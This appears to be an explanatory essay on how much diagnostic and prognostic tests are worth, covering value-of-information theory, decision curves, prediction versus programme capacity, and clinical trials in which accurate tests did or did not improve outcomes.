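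A test's apparent value can depend heavily on what it is compared with. *Establishing the Value of Diagnostic and Prognostic Tests in Health Technology Assessment* (Soares, Walker and colleagues, 2018) works through an invented disease that affects 60% of the patients tested. Treatment gains 0.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health) for a patient with the disease and loses 0.6 for a patient without it. Treatment is therefore worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 43%, so the best policy without a test is to treat everyone. An imperfect test that takes away 0.01 QALYs is worth 0.026 QALYs per patient compared with that policy. It would seem to be worth 0.266, about ten times as much, if it were compared with treating nobody.

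A perfect, free test in this example is worth 0.24, which matches the formula because 40% of patients do not have the disease and each of them avoids a loss of 0.6. Soares and colleagues also include a definitive test whose own costs use up 0.2 of this, leaving 0.04 if everyone gets it. The best strategy is worth 0.094. It gives everyone the imperfect test and then gives the definitive test only to those who test negative, so most patients never need the definitive test.

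The American decision theorist Ronald Howard set out a general way to value information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The mathematical theory of information that engineers already used dealt only in probabilities. Howard argued that it could not show how much a piece of information matters to someone making a decision, because it left out the consequences. On his approach, information is worth the expected outcome of the best decision with it, minus the expected outcome of the best decision without it. The value of perfect information is therefore the most anyone should pay for a real test.

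Free information never has a negative value under this definition, because a sensible decision-maker can ignore it. The useless treatment in the table gives −3.7 because the doctors follow a fixed rule and treat most people with positive results, whether or not the treatment works. If they knew the treatment was useless, they would stop, and the value of the test would be zero.

*Information Systems in Management Science*, an article on the value of information in business, calls Howard's definition straightforward but its application to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The definition is easier to apply in medicine, because researchers can often take prevalence from surveys, accuracy from studies of the test and B from trials of the treatment. However, Trikalinos and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients. If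 patients in a new clinic have milder disease, the formula needs new estimates of sensitivity and specificity as well as the new prevalence.

### Decision curves

Researchers who develop a test often have good data on its accuracy but no agreed values for B and H. Vickers and Elkin proposed decision curve analysis in 2006 to get around this. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the central formula:

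net benefit = Se × p − (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) × w

Here w is the odds at the treatment threshold. A threshold of H / (H + B) has odds of H / B, so for a free test that doctors always act on, net benefit is V / B. In the example w is 0.05, which means a doctor would accept 20 unnecessary treatments to treat one more case. The test finds 160 cases and 490 false positives per 10,000 people. Each false positive subtracts a twentieth of a case, so the net benefit is equivalent to finding about 136 cases with no false positives.

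Patients and doctors may disagree about w, since someone who fears the treatment will want a higher probability of disease before accepting it. The analyst therefore plots each test's net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. If one test is best across the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect which test to choose.

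Comparing net benefit can settle questions that accuracy leaves open. The article *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. Given one man with cancer and one without, the first model assigns the higher risk to the man with cancer 67% of the time, and the second does so 61% of the time. But the first model's predicted risks are also somewhat miscalibrated, meaning that they don't match how often cancer is found. A doctor can't tell from these facts which model would lead to better decisions about biopsies, but could tell by comparing the models' net benefit.

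Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, emphasise that the method works directly on a data set, without the outside data on costs, benefits and preferences that a full decision analysis needs. The treatment's effect therefore enters only through the choice of threshold. If a treatment did nothing, the right threshold would be 100%, but an analyst who assumed that it worked and plotted thresholds from 5% to 30% could still find a positive net benefit. A decision curve cannot show that a treatment works, though it is a good way to choose between tests once other evidence has shown this.

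### Better prediction or more capacity

These calculations all assume that doctors can treat as many people as they like, but treatment places are often limited. Suppose the test flags 650 of the 10,000 people, and there are only 100 places, filled at random. About 25 places would go to people with the disease, and the programme would prevent about four deaths, after subtracting the harm to people treated unnecessarily. It would prevent about eight with 200 places, or 20 with a perfect test and still only 100 places.

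Perfect tests are rare, however, so the practical question is whether a small improvement in prediction is worth more than a small increase in places. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) studies this question for public programmes. For example, more than half of US public schools use systems that predict which students are likely to drop out, so that counsellors can focus on them. A district could pay for better predictions or for more counsellors.

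In Perdomo's simplest model, the benefit of the programme varies from person to person along a bell curve. There are places for a share α of the population, and the planner gives them to the people with the highest predicted benefit. The average gain across the population is

α × μ + γ × σ × k

where μ is the average benefit of a place, σ is how much that benefit varies between people, and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. The last factor, k, depends only on α. The first term is what a lottery would achieve, and the second is what prediction adds.

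Perdomo then divides the gain from slightly more places by the gain from slightly better prediction, and calls the result the prediction-access ratio. When places are scarce, it is roughly γ / α. If the predictor explains 9% of the variation in benefit, γ is 0.3. If there are places for 2% of the population, α is 0.02 and the ratio is 15, so one more percentage point of places does about 15 times as much good as raising γ by 0.01. The ratio is usually larger when the benefit is all-or-nothing, like graduating on time.

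This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the two steps differ in size. With places for 2% of people, adding one percentage point enlarges the programme by half, whereas raising γ from 0.30 to 0.31 improves the correlation by only a thirtieth. Half is 15 times a thirtieth, which accounts for the whole ratio. Proportionally, the two improvements are worth about the same, as were a tenth more sensitivity and a tenth more follow-through in the group of 10,000. Adding places has a larger advantage if the average benefit is large compared with its variation, because even a lottery would then do a lot of good. Perdomo says planners must also compare costs. In this example, adding places is better value as long as an extra percentage point costs less than 15 times as much as raising γ by 0.01.

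He also limits the result to goods that help most of the people who could receive them, such as vaccines, cash or tutoring, and says it does not cover invasive medical examinations. It would not cover the treatment in the example of 10,000 people either, because that treatment harms people without the disease on average. Adding places to treat people outside the flagged group would therefore do more harm than good.

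Some programmes aim to find the people in greatest need rather than those who would benefit most. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) measure success by the share of the neediest people a programme reaches, which is its sensitivity at a given capacity, and treat false positives as harmless. They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because a little information helps a lot when predictions are no better than chance, and so does removing the last errors when predictions are almost perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. Between these extremes, adding places usually helps more than improving predictions. In their model, this holds whenever predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than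 people in need. The comparison is again between equal small steps, here one point of capacity and one point of variation explained.

They checked the model against German records of 274,515 jobseekers. About 15% of the unemployment spells in those records lasted more than a year. Their best predictor explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. An employment office that used it to select 10% of jobseekers would reach 28% of those heading for long-term unemployment, and selecting 25% would reach 56%. An office with exactly enough places for the people at risk would need places for roughly another 25% of all jobseekers to reach three-quarters of those at risk. A much simpler predictor, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper, reached only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk.

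When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assumed that an extra point of capacity cost four times as much as a point of prediction, prediction became the better investment in more situations, but adding places was still better where they were very scarce. None of these figures measures whether the office's support helps anybody find a job, and if it doesn't, neither investment is worth anything.

Newer work makes the general advice look less secure. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a cash programme using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. The programme can give money only to households that it identifies as poor through a short questionnaire. The questionnaire costs $13 per household, and a year's transfer costs $100 (both adjusted for local prices). They began with a programme that had surveyed 20% of households and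 paid 5%. If the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, paying another 1% of households did far more good than surveying another 1%, but it also cost about eight times as much. The two options therefore did about the same good per dollar, which means the programme was already dividing its money well.

They then changed only the measure of success, so that a dollar counted for more when it went to a poorer household. The same programme now needed more surveys and fewer recipients, because it was now important to tell the very poor from the fairly poor. Development economists use both measures, and neither is obviously wrong.

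The amount paid to each household mattered too. Under the second measure, larger payments made it more valuable to add recipients, and more recipients made it more valuable to raise payments. The best plan gave larger sums to fewer households when the budget was small, and smaller sums to many households when it was large. When planners could also adjust how many households to survey, the best plan no longer switched abruptly between these two approaches, and both the payments and the number of recipients rose more smoothly as the budget grew.

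## When the result does not change what is done

Doctors may ignore a test result, receive it after they have decided on treatment, or already plan to give the treatment it supports. These failures need different remedies. A sharper scan does not help if the surgeon disregards scans, and persuading doctors to trust a test achieves little if the test only confirms what they are already doing.

### Ignored results

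In *Randomized controlled trial of the role of positron emission tomography*, Viney, Boyer and colleagues (2004) describe an Australian trial of 184 patients whose lung cancer seemed to be at an early stage after the usual investigations. Half of them also had PET scans. The researchers expected the scans to reduce the proportion of patients who had a thoracotomy, an operation that opens the chest, by at least 10%, but surgeons kept operating despite the scans.

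The scans showed that 22 of the 91 patients in the PET group had more advanced cancer than doctors had thought. In 13% of patients, PET led doctors to investigate further or change their plans. In another 13%, it gave them information that could have changed their plans but didn't. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of thoracotomies avoided. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues report that the researchers attributed this to the surgeons' strong preference for operating on everyone with stage IIIA disease.

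Two other trials of about the same size had better results. *Effectiveness of positron emission tomography in the preoperative assessment of patients* (van Tinteren, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2002) found that 41% of patients had a futile thoracotomy after the usual investigations, compared with 21% of those who also had PET. An operation counted as futile if, for example, the lump was benign, the cancer had already spread too far, or the patient relapsed or died within a year. *Preoperative Staging of Lung Cancer with Combined PET–CT* (Fischer, Lassen and colleagues, 2009) used a combined PET and CT scanner. Of the 98 Danish patients assigned to the scan, 21 had a futile thoracotomy, compared with 38 of the 91 others.

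The Danish researchers had a linking rule, meaning they stated in advance which response would follow each result. A lung physician and a surgeon had to agree on how far the cancer had spread. Patients up to stage IIB could have surgery, while those with cancer in the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, or further away, could have chemotherapy. Surgeons examined those nodes directly in 94% of patients in the Danish trial, but in only 10 patients in the Australian trial.

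The surgeons' habits probably explain only part of the Australian result, because the patients also differed. In the Australian trial, 92% had stage I cancer, so there was less for PET to detect, while only about a third of the Danish patients had localised disease.

Doctors can also receive forecasts without changing what they do. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports on SUPPORT, an American study that first observed 4,301 people with life-threatening illnesses in five teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes a model, built with data on these patients, that estimates survival over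 the next 180 days.

The researchers then ran a trial with another 4,804 patients, in which they randomised groups of doctors, by specialty, to receive the survival estimates or not. The estimates came with forecasts of disability and CPR outcomes. A trained nurse also spoke repeatedly with patients, families and staff about what the patients wanted and how to control their pain.

The intervention changed very little. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their CPR preferences with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any sooner, and patients spent about as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died. The confidence intervals for these two outcomes exclude changes of more than about 15%. Doctors may have known their patients' wishes slightly better, but reported pain was, if anything,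 worse.

The trial does not show what the doctors thought of the forecasts. Some may have distrusted them, and others may have learned nothing new because they already knew roughly who was dying. Connors and colleagues concluded that more communication might not be enough to change established practice. GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later* draws a similar lesson but limits it to how hospitals worked in 1995.

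### Kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Hospital computers can detect it from routine blood tests of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. In an early trial at the University of Pennsylvania, doctors received an alert for 1,201 patients and no alert for 1,192 others. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of such systems, reports that the alerts did not affect how often doctors consulted kidney specialists, prescribed drugs that can harm the kidneys, or measured creatinine again. The alerts linked to a website with treatment guidelines, but according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, visits to the website did not increase.

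*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, with 6,030 patients in six hospitals. This time doctors noticed the alerts. They ordered somewhat more urine and creatinine tests and recorded the injury more often, according to Physician's Weekly. But patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others, according to an NHS summary. The relative risk was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.13.

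In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. F. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, said in *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (Medical Xpress, 2021) that doctors might have given too much intravenous fluid or been distracted, but that there was no "clear culprit". The difference comes from a subgroup of a trial with no overall effect, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance. If the alerts did cause the extra deaths, doctors in those hospitals must have responded to them harmfully.

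More specific alerts may get a more useful response. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, studied patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Zoler, in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that among more than 5,000 patients, the alerts led doctors to stop significantly more of these drugs, and one subgroup had better outcomes. A warning about a particular drug gives the doctor an obvious next step, which a warning about kidney injury alone does not.

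Doctors sometimes act on electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often and gave patients fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers after the injury. Kidney injuries were less likely to get worse, but patients were no less likely to die.

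### Results that come too late

In the trial of PCR, the fast genetic test for chest infections, doctors waited for the slower bacterial results, so even an instant PCR result would not have led to earlier treatment. To treat patients sooner, the doctors would have needed to agree which patients they could safely treat on the PCR result alone.

A quick test can also come at the wrong point in a consultation. A rapid influenza test may spare a child a blood test, but only if the doctor sees the result before ordering the blood test. Lee, Verbakel and colleagues (2018), in *The Clinical Utility of Point-of-Care Tests for Influenza in Ambulatory Care*, discuss a Korean emergency department where the rapid test had become routine. They suspect that doctors there were requesting it at the same time as blood tests, too late for the result to prevent them.

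Some patients never get the result. In the Danish trial, 11 of the 98 patients assigned to a PET–CT scan did not have one because the wait was too long or the equipment had technical problems.

### Treatment that would have happened anyway

Doctors who suspect tuberculosis often cannot wait the four to six weeks it takes to grow the bacteria on the traditional solid medium. Examining sputum under a microscope is quicker but misses about 40% of cases. In 2007, roughly 20% to 30% of patients treated for tuberculosis in low-income countries had no laboratory confirmation of the disease.

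*Liquid vs Solid Culture Medium to Evaluate Proportion and Time to Change* (Moreira, Huf and colleagues, 2015) compared the solid medium with a faster liquid one among 693 people with suspected tuberculosis in Rio de Janeiro. Positive results took an average of 11 days with the liquid medium and 32 days with the solid one. Doctors changed their initial treatment decision after the result for 10.1% of patients in the liquid group and 3.8% in the solid group, so the faster test succeeded on the trial's main outcome.

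However, doctors treated almost the same number of people for tuberculosis in both groups, 65 of 348 in the liquid group and 62 of 345 in the solid group. In the solid group, 50 patients had started treatment before their results arrived, compared with 34 in the liquid group. Doctors who expected a slow result seem to have relied more on their suspicions. The faster test therefore gave more patients a confirmed diagnosis before treatment, but could bring treatment forward only for those whose doctors would otherwise have waited.

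After six months, 72% of the treated patients in the liquid group and 79% in the solid group were cured. Chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers chose the sample size to detect changes in treatment, and recruitment ended early, so they could have missed a moderate effect on cures.

The results rarely led doctors in Rio to stop tuberculosis treatment. Only two patients stopped after their results, and seven whose sputum looked positive under the microscope continued despite a negative culture. The doctors may have been right to continue treating them, since a culture can miss the disease.

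The same problem has occurred with Xpert, a newer genetic test for tuberculosis. Moreira and colleagues cite an observational study in which Xpert was sensitive and fast, but patients were no less likely to die than under the previous practice of microscopy and culture. In TB-NEAT, a randomised trial that Theron and colleagues published in 2014, many patients were already receiving treatment because doctors suspected tuberculosis, so the better test could help fewer people.

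### One test, two prescriptions

The same test result can change one decision without changing another. Lee and colleagues pooled seven randomised trials of rapid influenza tests, with 4,324 participants, mostly young children in emergency departments. In the table, a relative risk below 1 means the outcome was less common with testing.

| Outcome | Trials | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
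|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral prescription | 3 | 2.65 | 1.95 to 3.60 |
| Antibiotic prescription | 7 | 0.97 | 0.82 to 1.15 |
| Routine blood tests | 7 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| Chest X-ray | 7 | 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| Admission to hospital | 2 | 0.93 | 0.61 to 1.42 |
| Return for more care | 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.29 |

A positive influenza test is a direct reason to prescribe an antiviral, which acts on the virus. It is a weaker reason to withhold antibiotics, because a child with influenza may also have a bacterial infection. A negative result does not help a clinician decide whether to prescribe antibiotics, because the illness could be bacterial or caused by another virus.

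Testing may reduce antibiotic use more among children with positive results than among children overall. In the three trials that reported them separately, children with positive results were 37% less likely to receive antibiotics, though the confidence interval ran from a 68% reduction to a 22% increase. If the 37% is right, a quarter of children test positive, and doctors would otherwise prescribe equally often to everyone, prescriptions would fall by only about 9% overall. A reduction of that size is within the confidence interval from the pooled trials.

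Non-randomised studies found a 36% fall in antibiotic prescriptions, but they had a higher risk of bias. None of the studies measured how long the children were ill or whether any died. The trials show that doctors used the result and that some children avoided needles and X-rays, but they do not show that the children recovered sooner.

### When it makes sense to ignore a result

A doctor who ignores a result may be making the right decision. Under the threshold rule, a result should change treatment only if it moves the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. The rapid tests in most of the influenza trials detect only about 54% of cases, with a specificity of about 98%. If 30% of children with symptoms have influenza, a child who tests negative still has about a one in six chance of having it. If the child is at high risk of complications and the drug is fairly safe, that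 chance may be high enough to justify prescribing the drug anyway.

Doctors may also trust the test but doubt the treatment. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 patients that combined a kidney alert with a set of recommended steps. Doctors diagnosed kidney injury more often and did more about it, but their patients fared no better. A doctor who had ignored the alert and spent the time on another patient might have done more good. This does not justify ignoring every alert, since stopping a drug that damages the kidneys may well help.

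The Australian surgeons' preference is harder to judge. They disagreed with the researchers at least partly about whether surgery helps people with stage IIIA cancer, which a clearer scan could not settle. The Danish trial gives only limited evidence that avoiding surgery is better. Median survival was 31 months with PET–CT and 49 months without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a real disadvantage. Most of the reduction in futile operations came from counting operations as futile when patients relapsed or died within a year. When those patients are left out, 28% of operations in the PET–CT group and 29% in the other group were futile. Fewer people in the PET–CT group had surgery, so the scan still spared some patients an operation.

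Hospitals could require doctors to follow a test's recommendation, but this helps only if following it is better than relying on the doctor's judgment. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) covered 27 trials of formulas that combine symptoms and test results to guide a diagnosis. In two Argentine trials, doctors had to follow a score for bacterial pneumonia. These trials, and a third in which following the rule was optional, showed that doctors could prescribe fewer antibiotics without worse outcomes for patients. Three trials of optional rules for feverish children found no improvement in care. Compulsion isn't always necessary, though, since antibiotic prescriptions fell by about 14% with scores for streptococcal throat infection that doctors were free to overrule.

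## When the response does not help the people flagged

A patient may be no better off even when a test result is right, arrives in time and changes the treatment. The people most likely to die are not always those the available treatment can save. When the treatment doesn't help, B in the formula for a test's value is zero, as it would be for an AI evaluation that triggered a useless safeguard.

### Two kinds of marker

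A prognostic marker is a measurement that predicts who will have a bad outcome, while a treatment-predictive marker predicts who will benefit from a particular treatment. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of patients alive after two years in two diseases, each with an old drug and a new one. Doctors can test for marker A in the first disease and marker B in the second.

| | Old drug | New drug | Gain from the new drug |
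|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A present | 20% | 20% | None |
| Marker A absent | 70% | 70% | None |
| Marker B present | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Marker B absent | 45% | 45% | None |

Marker A is strongly prognostic, because patients who have it are much more likely to die whichever drug they take. But it does not help a doctor choose between the drugs, since the new one is no better for anyone. Marker B does not predict survival on the old drug, since 45% of patients taking it survive whether or not they have the marker. Marker B is still the more useful test, because it identifies the patients who should switch to the new drug.

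Researchers often discover markers by following patients who all receive the same treatment. However large such a study is, it cannot show whether a marker is treatment-predictive, because that requires comparing patients with the same marker result who did and did not receive the treatment.

Some markers predict both who will do badly and who will benefit most from treatment. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of deaths in whoever takes it. In a group where 80% would otherwise die, it saves 20 people in every 100, and in a group where 20% would die, it saves five. Any marker that separates these groups also predicts who gains more from the drug. Cholesterol-lowering drugs may work like this. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) expect them to benefit people at high risk of heart disease more than people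 at low risk. So it is often reasonable to treat the patients with the worst outlook first, but not if their outlook is bad because the drugs do not work on them.

### Switching chemotherapy early

Breast cancer that has spread can shed cells into the blood, where laboratories can count them. A pooled analysis of 2,436 patients confirmed that women with five or more of these cells in 7.5 millilitres of blood tend to die sooner than women with fewer. However, *Are Circulating Tumor Cells (CTCs) Ready for Clinical Use in Breast Cancer?* notes that nobody originally meant this cut-off to guide treatment.

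If a woman's count of circulating tumour cells is still high after her first cycle of chemotherapy, the drug is probably not working, and her doctors could change it at once instead of waiting for a scan to show tumour growth. An American trial, SWOG S0500, tested this idea in women starting chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer. The ASCO Post's *Early Change in Chemotherapy Based on Elevated Circulating Tumor Cells* gives the results for 595 women.

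| Tumour cells in the blood | Women | Treatment | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low before chemotherapy | 276 | Original drug | 34.8 months |
| High at first, low after 21 days | 165 | Original drug | 22.9 months |
| High at first, still high after 21 days | 123 | Randomised to stay or switch | 13.1 months |

The other 31 women had high counts at first but had no second test, because they died, got worse or left the study.

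The test did very well as a forecast. But of the 123 women whose counts stayed high, the 59 who switched to another drug lived for a median of 12.5 months, and the 64 who stayed on the first drug lived for 10.7 months. (Both medians are below the 13.1 months for the whole group, probably because the researchers counted from randomisation, about three weeks after the starting point for the whole-group figure.) The gap between the medians is not evidence of a benefit, because the hazard ratio, which compares death rates over the whole follow-up, was 1.00. The cancer also progressed about as quickly in both groups. With only 123 women, though, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

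Daniel Hayes, one of the trial's leaders, told The ASCO Post that he had heard someone at a European meeting say, "The technology succeeded; it was the treatment that failed." He thought this summed up the study well. Hayes held patents related to the technology and had research funding from the company behind it, which gave him some reason to like the remark. The remark is fair about prognosis, but the trial also examined whether the test could identify women who would benefit from switching treatment, and the women it identified did not benefit.

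One explanation, given in *Liquid biopsy in metastatic breast cancer*, is that a persistently high count marks tumours that resist several common chemotherapy drugs. If so, a high count is a poor reason to switch from one of these drugs to another. The same count could become valuable if someone found a drug that worked on resistant tumours, which the investigators called for.

A smaller trial, Treat CTC, tried a different type of drug. According to *Utilization of Circulating Tumor Cells in the Management of Solid Tumors*, the trial enrolled 63 patients who still had tumour cells in their blood after chemotherapy and surgery. Half were assigned to trastuzumab, an antibody that the researchers hoped would attack those cells, and the rest to observation only. The researchers stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

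### Treating a relapse before it causes symptoms

Doctors can also respond to a bad result by giving the usual drugs sooner. Ovarian cancer often comes back after chemotherapy, and blood levels of the protein CA125 tend to rise months before a woman notices symptoms. In one study described in *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer*, a rise in CA125 predicted relapse with 86% sensitivity and 91% specificity. When doctors required a second raised reading, fewer than 2% of results were false positives.

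Many doctors measured CA125 regularly in women who were in remission. *Cancer antigen 125 in ovarian cancer surveillance*, a decision analysis published before the main trial's results, found no evidence that treating women as soon as their CA125 rose was better than waiting for other signs of relapse. It also noted that patients awaited each result so anxiously that doctors called the condition "CA-125 addiction".

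*Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer* (Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues, 2010) reports the trial that tested early treatment, MRC OV05/EORTC 55955. The trial registered 1,442 women in complete remission with normal CA125. They had an examination and a blood test every three months, but neither they nor their doctors saw the CA125 results. The coordinating centre randomised 529 women, each after her CA125 rose above twice the upper limit of normal. The doctors of the 265 women in the early group learned of the assignment and started chemotherapy within 28 days. The other 264 women continued as before, with their results still hidden, until an examination or symptoms revealed the relapse.

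The early group started chemotherapy about 4.8 months sooner but did not live longer. Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment. The hazard ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.20, so the trial rules out a large benefit, but early treatment could still lower the death rate by up to a fifth.

The researchers counted survival from randomisation, when the women in both groups had just had the same rise in CA125. If they had counted from the start of chemotherapy, early treatment would have seemed to add several months of life, only because the count began earlier for the women treated early. A doctor comparing her own patients could easily make this mistake.

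Early treatment also made women feel worse sooner. *Delayed Versus Immediate Start of Chemotherapy in Asymptomatic Patients With Advanced Cancer*, a meta-analysis that includes the trial, reports that women in the early group spent a median of 7.2 months in good overall health, compared with 9.2 months in the delayed group. The median time until their health first declined or they died was 3.2 months with early treatment and 5.8 months with delayed treatment. Chemotherapy probably caused much of this, but some of it may have come from learning that the cancer was back, which women in the delayed group did not yet know.

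The trial's sponsors concluded that women could safely wait. In EORTC's *Delaying chemotherapy can benefit women with relapsed ovarian cancer* (2010), Gordon Rustin said that going without routine CA125 measurement does not put women at a disadvantage. The journal article more cautiously describes the value of routine measurement as "not proven".

Many doctors found this hard to accept. In the commentary *Early Detection and Treatment of Ovarian Cancer Improves Outcome*, Coleman, a cancer specialist in Houston, praised the trial but raised several objections. The trial had left treatment after relapse to local practice, and he wanted it repeated with more use of platinum-based drug combinations and second operations. He thought a head start of a few months was probably too short to matter. He also noted that hardly any randomised trial of treatment for recurrent ovarian cancer had shown longer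 survival, and that women with an early relapse might be good candidates for trials of new biological and immune therapies.

None of this casts doubt on CA125 as a sign of relapse. If the treatments for relapse barely prolonged life, giving them sooner could not have achieved much, which explains the result more than it undermines it. The objection about surgery is more serious. The review of CA125 reports that women who had a second operation because of a rise in CA125, before they had symptoms, went longer without progression than women whose relapse was already apparent. But the comparison was not randomised, and finding a relapse earlier makes the time without progression seem longer even if the operation does nothing.

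It is still unclear whether newer drugs have changed the answer. PARP inhibitors, which interfere with a cancer cell's ability to repair its DNA, came into use after the trial had ended. Evidence that such a drug prolongs life after a relapse would not be enough to justify testing for CA125, because the drug might work just as well if doctors waited for symptoms. Researchers would have to compare early and delayed treatment again, using the new drugs in both groups. Coleman was not optimistic about repeating the trial, given how patients had reacted to its findings. In the meantime, he told patients that they had time to think before starting treatment.

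### A gene test that prevents a drug reaction

Abacavir is an effective HIV drug, but 2% to 9% of the people who took it used to develop a hypersensitivity reaction, with symptoms such as fever, rash and vomiting. The reaction usually starts within six weeks and goes away when the patient stops the drug, but restarting it can be fatal. In 2002, researchers linked the reaction to a gene variant called HLA-B*57:01.

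PREDICT-1, a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, randomised 1,956 patients to usual care or to a test for the variant before treatment. Carriers in the tested group did not receive abacavir. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* reports that doctors diagnosed the reaction in 7.8% of the usual-care group and 3.4% of the tested group. These diagnoses were unreliable, because many other things cause fever and a rash. When the researchers counted only reactions that a skin patch test confirmed, the figures were 2.7% and zero.

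The test is much less accurate at predicting whether an individual carrier will react. According to *Parsing interindividual drug variability*, only 48% of carriers who take abacavir have a confirmed reaction, so about half of those who avoid the drug do so needlessly. But a carrier can usually take a different HIV drug, so a false positive does fairly little harm, while a missed case could be fatal. Doctors need to test about 25 people to prevent one reaction.

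The variant is a clear example of a treatment-predictive marker. Carriers and non-carriers differ in their risk of this reaction only if they take abacavir, and the response to a positive result is to avoid the drug that causes it. The rule linking the test result to treatment is also firm. *Understanding the Economic Value of Molecular Diagnostic Tests* notes that American and European guidelines recommend abacavir only for people who have tested negative.

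One early worry was whether the test would work for everybody, since 84% of the PREDICT-1 patients were white. A study with 78 Black participants found that the variant predicted the reaction poorly among them, with a sensitivity of at most 16%. But SHAPE, a later study of confirmed reactions, found a sensitivity of 100% in both Black and white Americans. The earlier study may have found a lower sensitivity because it was small, or because it counted illnesses that were not reactions to abacavir.

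### Newborn screening before and after a treatment

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. It affects roughly one baby in 10,000 to 15,000. Children with the most common form show signs by six months, never sit up unsupported and typically live only two years without treatment, according to *CDC's Laboratory Activities to Support Newborn Screening for Spinal Muscular Atrophy*. About 95% of patients lack the same piece of one gene, so a laboratory can find most cases from a spot of blood taken soon after birth.

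For years, finding a case early would have given the parents more time to prepare, but no treatment could have slowed the child's disease. That changed in December 2016, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug nusinersen. It approved a gene therapy in May 2019 and a third treatment in August 2020.

*Massachusetts' Findings from Statewide Newborn Screening for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes how the state set up a working group on screening as early as 2015. Its advisory committee voted for screening after a successful programme in Taiwan and the arrival of the new treatments, and testing began in January 2018. The disease joined the national list of recommended conditions in July 2018, 19 months after the first drug approval. *Landscape of Spinal Muscular Atrophy Newborn Screening in the United States* (Hale, Ojodu and Singh, 2021) reports that 34 states had full programmes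 by June 2021. The treatments also encouraged laboratories to develop reliable screening tests, so in this case an effective response led to better detection.

Children with spinal muscular atrophy do best when treatment starts before symptoms. *Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, a review of diagnosis and treatment, explains that in the severe form the loss of nerve cells is irreversible and begins around birth, so by the time a baby is visibly weak, she has lost cells that no drug can restore. If nusinersen had worked equally well at any age, its arrival would not have been enough to justify early detection, because doctors could have waited for symptoms, as with CA125.

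The test itself performs well. *A Five-Year Review of Newborn Screening for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (Wong, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) reports that Utah screened 239,844 infants between 2018 and 2023. Fourteen tested positive, and 13 of them had the disease. The researchers knew of no missed cases, though a test that looks for the usual missing piece of the gene is expected to miss about one affected child in 20.

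No randomised trial like PREDICT-1 supports this programme. The evidence comes from animal studies and from clinical experience of treating children before and after symptoms appear. That is weaker in principle, but when a disease usually kills children by the age of two, a treated child who is walking at three is hard to explain without the treatment. Screening also finds babies who would have had the mildest childhood form. The case is less clear for them because they can live into adulthood without treatment.

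### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate her chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled her risk low, moderate or high. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that about 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and under 70% of high-risk students.

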